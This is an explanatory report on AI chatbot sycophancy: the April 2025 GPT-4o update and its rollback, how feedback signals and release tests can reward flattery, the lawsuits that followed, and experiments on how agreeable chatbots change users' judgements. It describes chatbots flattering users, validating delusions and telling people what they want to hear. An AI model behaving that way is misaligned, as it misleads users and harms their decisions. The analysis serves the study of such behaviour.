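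The April update combined changes to the model's use of feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These votes are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

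An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. A user describes a poor business plan, and the model produces an honest response and a flattering one. Training makes the response with the higher total score more likely. The primary signal gives the honest response 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 20% of the total score, the honest response scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. The two responses score equally when thumbs make up about 29%, and at 40% the flattering response scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64.

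Two changes that are harmless separately can also do harm together. When the thumbs signal has a weight of 27%, the honest response still wins narrowly, by 0.692 to 0.681. But if memory also lets the model tailor its flattery to the user, and this raises the flattering response's thumbs score from 0.9 to 1, the flattering response wins by 0.708 to 0.692. The higher score would make no difference if the thumbs signal had no weight, so staff who tested each change separately would have approved both. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

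OpenAI then ran its pre-release checks on the combined model. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the release tests measured it. In a small A/B test, the people who received the new version seemed to like it. However, some of the expert testers who talk with each new model reported that its behaviour felt slightly off.

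OpenAI decided to trust good figures over a few people's unfavorable impressions of the model, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

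In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help against flattery that people tire of, but it would do little for people who never find out that they acted on bad advice, such as the man who sold his car.

### What employees told the New York Times

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI hired a firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that the tracking was controversial at the time because colleagues cared about impressive research and didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

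For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and picked a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the responses of one of these, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. In its account of the release, OpenAI attributes the decision to positive signals from users who tried the model and lists "usage patterns" among the things it normally measures, but doesn't mention that users returned to HH more often.

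Both accounts trace the problem to user approval. The teams that examined HH after its withdrawal concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The accounts differ on how much the company knew beforehand. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both statements could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. In that case, the people who noticed the flattery lacked the authority to stop it, and better testing would have solved only part of the problem.

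The accounts also differ on what the rollback achieved. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, which dated from late March and which staff called GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

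GG's survival matters to the argument that dissatisfied customers keep chatbots honest. Customers forced OpenAI to act by complaining at once that HH was calling them geniuses. When one of them mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. The complaints got rid of the most conspicuous flattery, but OpenAI went back to serving a milder form to hundreds of millions of people a day. This fits the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which a user who had been warned about sycophancy had the most trouble detecting it at moderate levels.

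The published accounts don't show why people in the A/B test liked a version that others hated. The difference may arise because the test averaged over everyone, including people who never complain, whereas the public reaction came from OpenAI's most vocal users. Flattery may also please people in a single answer but annoy them after a weekend of it, or they may have noticed it only once others pointed it out. These explanations lead to different predictions about whether a longer test would have caught the problem.

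Some of the employees spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, and OpenAI wrote its account within a week of the rollback, with its reputation at stake. The two accounts still agree on the main points, which is good evidence that user approval distorted both the training and the choice of which version to release in this case. They don't show how often this happens. OpenAI investigated HH because the flattery was blatant, and it might never have investigated a smaller shift. Neither account compares the decisions of people who used HH with those of people who used GG, so the harm to users' judgement remains unmeasured.

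### How choosing a release can favour flattery

HH's training rewarded popular answers directly. Removing the thumbs signal may not be enough to prevent flattery, because it can also spread through the choice of which version to release, even if every training step rewards only accuracy.

Suppose a company has five candidate versions of a chatbot that differ by chance in how useful and how pleasant they are. A typical difference in usefulness changes the share of users who return each day by 0.1 percentage points. A typical difference in pleasantness changes it by 0.2 points, because users notice charm more readily than accuracy. If the two qualities vary independently, the share of users who return typically differs between candidates by √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22 points.

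The company releases whichever candidate brings back the most users. If the differences between candidates are normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.16 times the typical difference above the mean, a gain of 0.26 points. Each quality contributes in proportion to the square of its typical effect, so pleasantness accounts for 0.21 points of the gain and usefulness for 0.05. The released candidate is usually a little more useful than the average one, but four-fifths of its advantage comes from being more pleasant.

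The outcome is worse if pleasing versions tend to be less useful, for example because they hold back unwelcome facts. If the correlation between the two qualities is below −0.5, the winner is on average less useful than the other candidates, though it still brings people back more often. The effect can also accumulate over several updates, even if nobody at the company wants a more flattering chatbot. After five updates in a row, each starting from the last winner and with as much variation as before, pleasantness alone will have raised daily returns by about one percentage point if the two qualities are independent.

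But selection of this kind is much weaker than training. Picking one version out of five conveys at most about 2.3 bits of information, while training repeatedly adjusts a model according to the scores of individual responses. An A/B test can only choose among behaviours the candidates already show. Other tests can remove the worst candidates beforehand, as OpenAI's tests of intelligence and safety did. Those tests would have stopped a version that was bad at mathematics, but not one that told the car owner what he wanted to hear.

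The thumbs signal probably produced much of HH's flattery, and the A/B test then favoured the flattering version. The episode is therefore better evidence that a release test can let flattery through than that such tests create it on their own.

### The target for daily users

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 as ChatGPT's new default model. It was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists working with the non-profit group Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. These results concern people in distress and are limited evidence about advice on ordinary decisions. The release does show that OpenAI was willing to offer a model that some customers liked less. Users complained that GPT-5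 was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo of goals, one of which was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

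OpenAI could meet such a target without flattering anyone, by giving better answers or attracting new customers. It could also meet it with the same customers, if people who had opened ChatGPT on 10 days a month began to open it on 10.5. A version like HH, which brings people back more often, would count towards the target whatever their reason for returning. The target also makes it harder for a team to argue against releasing a model when its only objection is an uneasy feeling.

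The memo also gives some reason to doubt that competition will favour accurate chatbots. In this case, competition led managers to set a usage goal, and they attributed the weakness to the chatbot's failure to connect with people. The reporting doesn't mention wrong answers. A warmer tone doesn't necessarily make advice less accurate. But if the training that makes a model warmer also makes it more agreeable, a company that measures only usage won't notice that the model has become more agreeable.

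Altman said in mid-October that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that customers could soon choose among several personalities. When the company released its GPT-5.1 models, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo warned in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that personalisation would not help people if it only reinforced their worldview. She compared this to being able to edit her husband so that he always agreed with her. She said the company was still debating where to set limits and how to put long-term value ahead of short-term satisfaction.

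### OpenAI's case that its interests match its users'

According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether people do what they came to do. OpenAI says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes their return as evidence that they find ChatGPT useful. It argues that people will want to subscribe for the long term if ChatGPT really helps them.

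Turley bases a similar argument on the subscription model. *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a summary of an interview with him, reports his view that a company with no incentive to maximise time in its product has a structural reason to avoid sycophancy. In *Lessons from Nick Turley*, Buteau quotes him as saying on a podcast that a user's return after three months is clear proof that the company did something right.

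The first half of this argument holds for flat-fee subscribers, because their extra queries cost the provider money, and OpenAI has taken some steps that fit its stated aims. In August 2025, ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions. OpenAI also announced that the chatbot should help users weigh the pros and cons of decisions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, without giving a verdict. This would leave less room for a flattering verdict, but users who would benefit from a clear answer may not get one.

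The second half is weaker, because a flat fee still rewards OpenAI for keeping subscribers, whether they stay for good advice or pleasant agreement. OpenAI's argument works only if returning users are a reliable sign of usefulness, and HH is a counterexample from its own product if the employees are right about its daily returns. Three months is a better test than one day because people have longer to discover mistakes, but it doesn't account for mistakes they never discover. The argument from subscriptions also leaves out OpenAI's growing revenue from advertising.

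A provider can reduce its dependence on such signals by testing for sycophancy directly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and that some experts were astonished that OpenAI had none in place three years later. OpenAI was developing one when it released HH, and sped up the work afterwards. In its second explanation, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch.

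OpenAI's promise to block releases addresses the decision that went wrong in April 2025. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has kept it, because a blocked release leaves no public trace. The best evidence would be a version that did well with users but that OpenAI held back because of its sycophancy score.

### Investigations and lawsuits

American states have since tried to obtain the internal records, and several have sued. State Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies in December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They cited OpenAI's explanation of how thumbs-up data can make answers more sycophantic, and warned that such answers might break state laws. They asked the companies to separate "revenue optimization" from decisions about model safety, to judge staff and managers on safety as well as user growth or revenue, and to publish sycophancy test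 results before each release.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI makes money by having ChatGPT affirm whatever users tell it, and that the company designed the chatbot to prolong conversations by suggesting more to discuss. Longer conversations allegedly provide more training data and lead people to buy more expensive subscriptions. The complaint describes Allan Brooks, the man who believed he had made a mathematical discovery. ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to work out his theory fully, and he bought one immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the conversations and found that the chatbot had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages to him and flattered him in 91%.

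If the account is accurate, OpenAI earned money from a delusion that its product had encouraged. That would not show that OpenAI designed the product to encourage delusions, and Florida bases its claims on "information and belief" except where they concern the company's public statements. OpenAI says the sycophancy of April 2025 was unintended. The complaint also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence of sycophancy, because it depends on what people asked and how often "yes" was the right answer.

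Eleven days later, OpenAI received a subpoena from New York's attorney general, Letitia James (ConsumerAffairs, *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*), that could produce better evidence. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of the documents sought, which includes records on advertising, user engagement and retention, and model sycophancy. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and took the concerns seriously (ABC News, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms*, 2026). Records of how different versions affected retention, and of who approved them despite objections, could show whether HH was an exception.

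On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that it abused this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, linked the alleged harm to a race "to have the most users". The states rely on consumer protection laws, so the cases may depend more on whether OpenAI told the truth about ChatGPT's safety than on why the chatbot flatters people.

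OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep improving them, but acknowledged that no system can be perfect. It also told the Associated Press that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). That average gives little information about the heaviest users. When researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month in 2024, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though distress may have led some of them to use it more.

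Lawsuits could change companies' financial incentives. In a similar case, New Mexico won $942 million in penalties and other relief from Meta, equal to about 7% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The risk of losing that much gives a company a financial reason to listen when its testers object to a model. But the states' cases are about suicides, shootings and dangerous medical advice, where the harm is visible and lawyers can compare it with a record of the conversation. A man who sells a car in good condition because a chatbot agreed with him loses a few thousand dollars at most and is unlikely to sue.

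## Experiments with chatbots that agree with their users

Researchers can randomly assign people to chatbots that agree with them to different degrees and compare what they think or do afterwards. This tests whether flattery changes people's decisions, which company records and lawsuits do not show. Two large experiments that appeared in 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, people who talked to an agreeable chatbot were more certain that they had been right in a quarrel, and they liked that chatbot better. In the other, people moved away from their initial leaning after talking to a chatbot that mostly supported it, and they slightly disliked a version that supported it more.

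### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. The researchers sent 11 models a total of 11,587 prompts. About 3,000 were requests for everyday advice, 2,000 were Reddit posts about disputes in which the forum's readers had voted that the writer was to blame, and the rest described harmful, deceptive or illegal acts. Among the replies that took a position on the user's action, the researchers counted how many endorsed it.

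People endorsed the user's action in 39% of the everyday requests, and the researchers report that the models' average was 48% higher. The models also endorsed 51% of the actions that forum readers had condemned and 47% of the harmful acts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. That figure matches the average of the other three (48%, 51% and 47%), so both it and the 48% are probably gaps in percentage points, which would mean that the models endorsed about 87% of actions in the everyday requests. Forum readers can misjudge a dispute, but the researchers got similar results using the judgements of paid online workers instead.

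The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama 3, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The results are for models from 2025 or earlier, since almost the same figures appear in a 2025 version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined they had written a forum post that readers had condemned but GPT-4o had endorsed. Each read a reply that either affirmed or criticised the writer's behaviour. In another experiment, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot the researchers had set up either to affirm or to disapprove. Afterwards, everyone rated on 7-point scales how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the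 relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was after affirmation than after criticism.

| Experiment | People | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| The person's own quarrel, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

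The effects were smallest for people's own quarrels, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. A warm tone made no difference to people's judgements. People trusted a reply less if they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

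People also rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with a similar question. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy and that market forces alone are unlikely to do so.

The experiments compared affirmation only with disapproval. None included a group that received no advice, so a difference of one point could mean that affirmation raised people's opinion of themselves, that disapproval lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues had considered neutral replies, but readers often took these as agreement. The affirming chatbot in the live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did, which makes that half of the comparison realistic, but providers do not sell a chatbot that reliably disapproves.

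Nobody established who had been right in the 800 real quarrels. Someone who behaved well has no reason to apologise, and affirmation might have helped them. The imagined disputes are better evidence that chatbots can mislead, because hundreds of forum readers can at least notice what a one-sided adviser leaves out.

### Thirty decisions with and without advice

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, added the missing group, who decided without a chatbot. In March 2026, they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each of them ten decisions, drawn at random from 30 that other economists had assembled. Participants split money between a savings account and a stock fund, chose how much to give a stranger, estimated a tax bill or forecast a company's earnings. Most of the decisions could affect their pay.

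Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. The researchers then had them either decide immediately or first chat for up to four minutes with one of two chatbots. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and had the same instructions, except that one was also told to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Each chat opened with a ready-made message stating the participant's leaning, and participants could edit the message before sending it.

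To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed arguments on each side of every decision, such as the pay and the tedium of a counting job. Another model then marked which ones the chatbot raised. With the ordinary instructions, 62% of the chatbot's arguments supported the participant's leaning. The extra sentence increased this share to 77%. Four research assistants rated a sample of the conversations, and their ratings broadly matched the model's.

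The researchers then compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. They measured the gap in standard deviations, based on the spread of choices among people who had no chatbot. Without a chatbot, the groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. The baseline chatbot reduced the gap to 0.81, with both groups moving towards the middle by about the same amount. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 1.00, statistically indistinguishable from the gap without a chatbot.

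One of the decisions shows how the baseline chatbot, though mostly supportive, could still change someone's mind. Three strangers each decide how much of $3 to put into a shared fund, which grows by 20% and is then divided equally. One participant leaned towards contributing little. The baseline chatbot explained that each dollar would return only 40 cents to the contributor, but also pointed out that the group would gain and suggested a moderate amount. The participant contributed $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning talked to the more sycophantic chatbot, which praised the value of past experience with ungenerous people. That participant contributed nothing.

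The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. It widened noticeably only when people decided what they would pay for coffee, and that result was only borderline statistically significant. Of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite, that a sycophantic chatbot would move people's choices further apart, though the survey had drawn their attention to sycophancy just before asking.

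The size of the effect depends partly on three tasks that offered only two options. In such tasks, almost everyone chooses the option they lean towards, so nearly any change of mind narrows the gap. When the researchers used participants' certainty instead of their choices for these three tasks, the convergence fell from about 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations but remained clearly different from zero.

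Convergence does not in itself mean better decisions, because two people's estimates would also converge if a chatbot gave them the same wrong tax figure. Seven of the tasks had a correct answer, and on these the baseline chatbot reduced the average error by 0.12 standard deviations. This small improvement is direct evidence that advice from a sycophantic chatbot can make judgements more accurate. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors by 0.10 or 0.04 standard deviations, depending on the statistical method, and the researchers could not reliably distinguish its effect from the baseline's.

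Both chatbots also made people more confident. On the 23 tasks without a correct answer, confidence rose by 0.13 standard deviations with the baseline chatbot and by 0.20 with the more sycophantic one, which had changed people's minds less.

The chatbot's arguments seem to have mattered more than its compliments, since the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than how flattering the chatbot was. Choices also converged more when the chatbot stated more checkable facts, but the length of the chat made no difference. These correlations within the experiment don't establish causation, because participants' own questions influenced what the chatbot told them.

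### How slanted advice can bring people together

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence with a model in which people expect the chatbot to slant its answers toward their views and correct for it. Suppose two people own identical cars. One expects to sell hers for $5,000, the other expects $3,000 for his, and the chatbot's evidence suggests $4,500. Here μ is a user's prior estimate, s is the evidence, m is the chatbot's answer, and d is +1 for the owner with the higher estimate and −1 for the owner with the lower one.

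The chatbot gives the answer that maximises

−(m − s)² + 2βdm

The first part penalises the chatbot for departing from the evidence, and the second rewards it for leaning towards the user. At the best answer, a small change in m no longer helps, so −2(m − s) + 2βd = 0, which gives m = s + βd. The chatbot therefore shifts its answer by β, the slant, in the direction the user leans.

The users do not know the exact slant, but they expect it to be β̂ and subtract that amount. They then average the result with their own estimate:

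final estimate = (1 − w)μ + w[s + (β − β̂)d]

The weight w equals the variance of the user's initial belief (a measure of their uncertainty) divided by the sum of that variance, the variance of the chatbot's errors and the variance of its slant. If these variances are 1, 1 and 0.5, then w is 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4.

Subtracting the low owner's final estimate from the high owner's removes s, because both received advice based on the same evidence. If Δμ is the initial gap between them, what remains is

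gap after advice = (1 − w)Δμ + 2w(β − β̂)

Δμ is $2,000. If the owners anticipate the slant correctly, the gap falls to 0.6 × $2,000 = $1,200. If the slant exceeds their expectation by $500, the gap falls only to $1,200 + 0.8 × $500 = $1,600.

| Actual slant | Expected slant | Chatbot's answers | Owners' final estimates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $500 | $5,000 and $4,000 | $4,800 and $3,600 | $1,200 |
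| $500 | $0 | $5,000 and $4,000 | $5,000 and $3,400 | $1,600 |
| $1,000 | $500 | $5,500 and $3,500 | $5,000 and $3,400 | $1,600 |
| $1,500 | $500 | $6,000 and $3,000 | $5,200 and $3,200 | $2,000 |

Advice drives the owners further apart only if the unexpected part of the slant exceeds half the initial gap, or $1,000 here. This threshold doesn't depend on w. The second row describes naive owners, who take the answers at face value. They still end up closer together than they started, but the owner who expected $5,000 learns nothing because the chatbot repeated her own figure.

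The formula also fits the experiment's main results. If participants expected exactly the slant the baseline chatbot had, the fall in the gap from 1.03 to 0.81 implies a weight of about 0.21. The more sycophantic chatbot's extra slant is then about 0.44 standard deviations, slightly less than the 0.51 that would have prevented any convergence.

This fit doesn't show that people correct for slant. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than the others, as they should if people learn from experience what to expect. But frequent users may also have converged more because they ask better questions. The quarrel experiments cast doubt on the explanation, because many participants described the affirming chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and people wouldn't describe an adviser that way if they were correcting for its bias.

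The model also assumes that the chatbot has its own evidence and uses the same evidence for everyone. That assumption is reasonable for a question about a tax bill. But when someone asks about a quarrel, the chatbot gets only that person's account, so two friends who each consult it about the same argument would give it different evidence. Their opinions could then move apart even if the chatbot had no slant.

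Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 conflicts, each told once from either side. With no special instructions, in 25% of cases the model told both parties that they were not in the wrong. Instructions to put accuracy first lowered this to 19%, and instructions to agree as much as possible raised it to 63%. Both people in a dispute can be blameless, so not all of these verdicts are mistakes, but the instructions, rather than the facts of the conflicts, caused the rise to 63%.

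### Whether users want more agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated each conversation and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later decision. The researchers acted on one of these choices for one participant in a hundred. People rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the baseline on 5-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The model made a larger difference, as people were about 5 percentage points more likely to want the newer GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o. These participants evidently cared more about having a better model than about hearing more agreement.

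The result seems to conflict with a direct test of what people choose. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, asked 500 people to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic chatbot. The reported statistics imply that about 125 and 102 people chose the other two. Those who picked the sycophantic chatbot often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

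All three chatbots ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the neutral one was less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues had a second model remove any remaining validating language from its answers. Their experiment therefore shows that people prefer validation to none, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann studied whether people wanted more validation than they already got.

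Naveed and Fain assigned 200 people to discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One put accuracy first, one had no special instructions (the default), and two were sycophantic to different degrees. Participants gave the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the default. They also trusted it less and found it less respectful. Ratings of the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from those of the default.

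In a separate test, the researchers had a simulated user repeatedly press each version to accept a wrong answer. The share of correct answers at the end was 82% for the accuracy-first version, 60% for the default, 45% for the mildly sycophantic version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. A provider that switched from the default to the accuracy-first version would have seen its satisfaction ratings fall, but one that switched to the strongly sycophantic version would have seen no clear drop. The participants had little chance to notice the difference in accuracy because they were discussing matters of opinion, but people who ask for personal advice are often in the same position.

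These results suggest that people like a chatbot more when it agrees with them more, but only up to roughly the level of agreement in current products. Conlon and Schwardmann think companies may already have found the level that users like best. If so, competition gives companies little reason to make chatbots more sycophantic, but it also discourages them from making chatbots much less so.

The A/B test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update doesn't quite fit this pattern, because users came back more often to the new version, which turned out to be more flattering than its predecessor. The new version also differed in other ways. But this test is the only one of these comparisons that recorded whether people returned. The experiments relied on ratings, stated intentions and choices within a single session, and participants were never asked to pay.

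The effect of a chatbot's agreement is hard to separate from the effect of its tone. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version may have scored lower because of its tone rather than its disagreement, but their experiment could not determine which. At MIT, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are testing how people respond to different levels of sycophancy. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, they distinguish numerical sycophancy, which moves an answer towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. If people mainly want the verbal kind, a provider could please them without making its chatbot's answers less accurate.

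There is some evidence for this from politics. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 Americans discuss gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare with a chatbot. The last of their three experiments compared chatbots that supplied facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. The same division appears in the quarrel experiments, where warmth left people's judgements unchanged, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's data, where arguments predicted choices better than flattery did.

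### What chatbots on the market do

If competition rewarded more agreement, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by sending the 60 opening messages from their experiment, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. These included models released up to September 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

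Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with an extra one-sentence instruction. Among models released since 2024, the share of supporting arguments fell by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from no change. Given the reported p-value of 0.77, an increase of more than about 1.5 points a year is unlikely. By comparison, the extra instruction in the experiment raised the share by 15 points.

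This is good evidence that competition has not made models steadily more one-sided about decisions of this kind. It is weaker evidence about the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, or about long conversations, because the researchers rated only each model's first short reply. The models also had no memory of earlier chats, and OpenAI found that such memory could make sycophancy worse. A trend over several years would also miss brief lapses, such as an update that a company withdraws within days.

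The absence of a trend could mean that users don't want more agreement, as Conlon and Schwardmann's demand figures suggest. It could also mean that some users want it but companies train against it, especially since the public reaction to the GPT-4o update. A lack of demand would be stable, but companies would train against agreement only as long as they thought the effort worthwhile.

### Why the results on judgement differ

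The experiments used different models and, more importantly, compared the agreeing chatbot with different alternatives.

| Experiment | Models used in the conversations | Subject | Agreeing chatbot compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A customised model (2025) | Quarrels | A disapproving chatbot |
| Rathje and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini (2025) | Politics | A challenging chatbot, a default one and a chat about pets |
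| Conlon and Schwardmann | GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 (March 2026) | Economic decisions | A less sycophantic chatbot and no chatbot |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | GPT-4o (January to April 2026) | Personal dilemmas | Neutral and challenging chatbots, and no chatbot |
| Naveed and Fain | GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | Policy opinions and emails | A default and an accuracy-first chatbot |

The two large experiments conflict less than they appear to. Both found that the more agreeable of two chatbots left people closer to their starting position. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared a chatbot with no chatbot, and found that even a sycophantic one moved people away from that position. Cheng and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their results do not contradict that finding. The comparison with no chatbot is relevant to someone deciding whether to consult one at all, while the comparison between chatbots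 is relevant to a provider deciding which version to release.

The political experiments support this reading because they included several comparisons at once. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, one instructed to question them, or a default chatbot with neither instruction. Others discussed cats and dogs. Across the three experiments, validating chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann report that the default chatbots had no effect on attitudes. People also considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, which again suggests that users do not correct for a chatbot's agreement.

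Ibrahim and colleagues ran the study most like the quarrel experiments, but they compared the sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one instead of a disapproving one. They had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with one of the two chatbots. After one conversation, those who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and they were no worse at seeing that person's point of view. A good part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the disapproving chatbot. But the two teams measured different outcomes, and people can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more. A neutral chatbot may also have some of the same effect as a sycophantic one if people take neutral replies as agreement.

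How one-sided the chatbot is also matters. Even the more sycophantic chatbot in the economic experiment gave nearly a quarter of its arguments for the other side, and those arguments could still change minds. The replies in the quarrel experiments either endorsed the person's behaviour or condemned it. If an adviser never mentions the other side, people can't use its advice to correct their views, however well they understand its bias.

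The subject probably matters too, though not only because quarrels involve morality. Conlon and Schwardmann found about as much convergence in tasks with a moral side, such as sharing money, as in the others. But those tasks involved anonymous strangers and a choice not yet made, whereas someone describing a quarrel has already acted, cares about the other person and has a reputation to defend, at least in their own eyes. The chatbot also has less information about a quarrel, because it gets only the user's account, while in the experiments it was given the rules of the game.

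Even correct advice may not help. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports an experiment in which 557 people did a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960. People doing this task try to discover a hidden rule, and they tend to look only for examples that fit their guess. The experiment compared an ordinary GPT chatbot with feedback that confirmed or contradicted people's guesses. Conlon and Schwardmann read the results as evidence that using AI may strengthen this habit. A chatbot that helps with a tax calculation may therefore hinder someone who needs to find out that their first idea is wrong.

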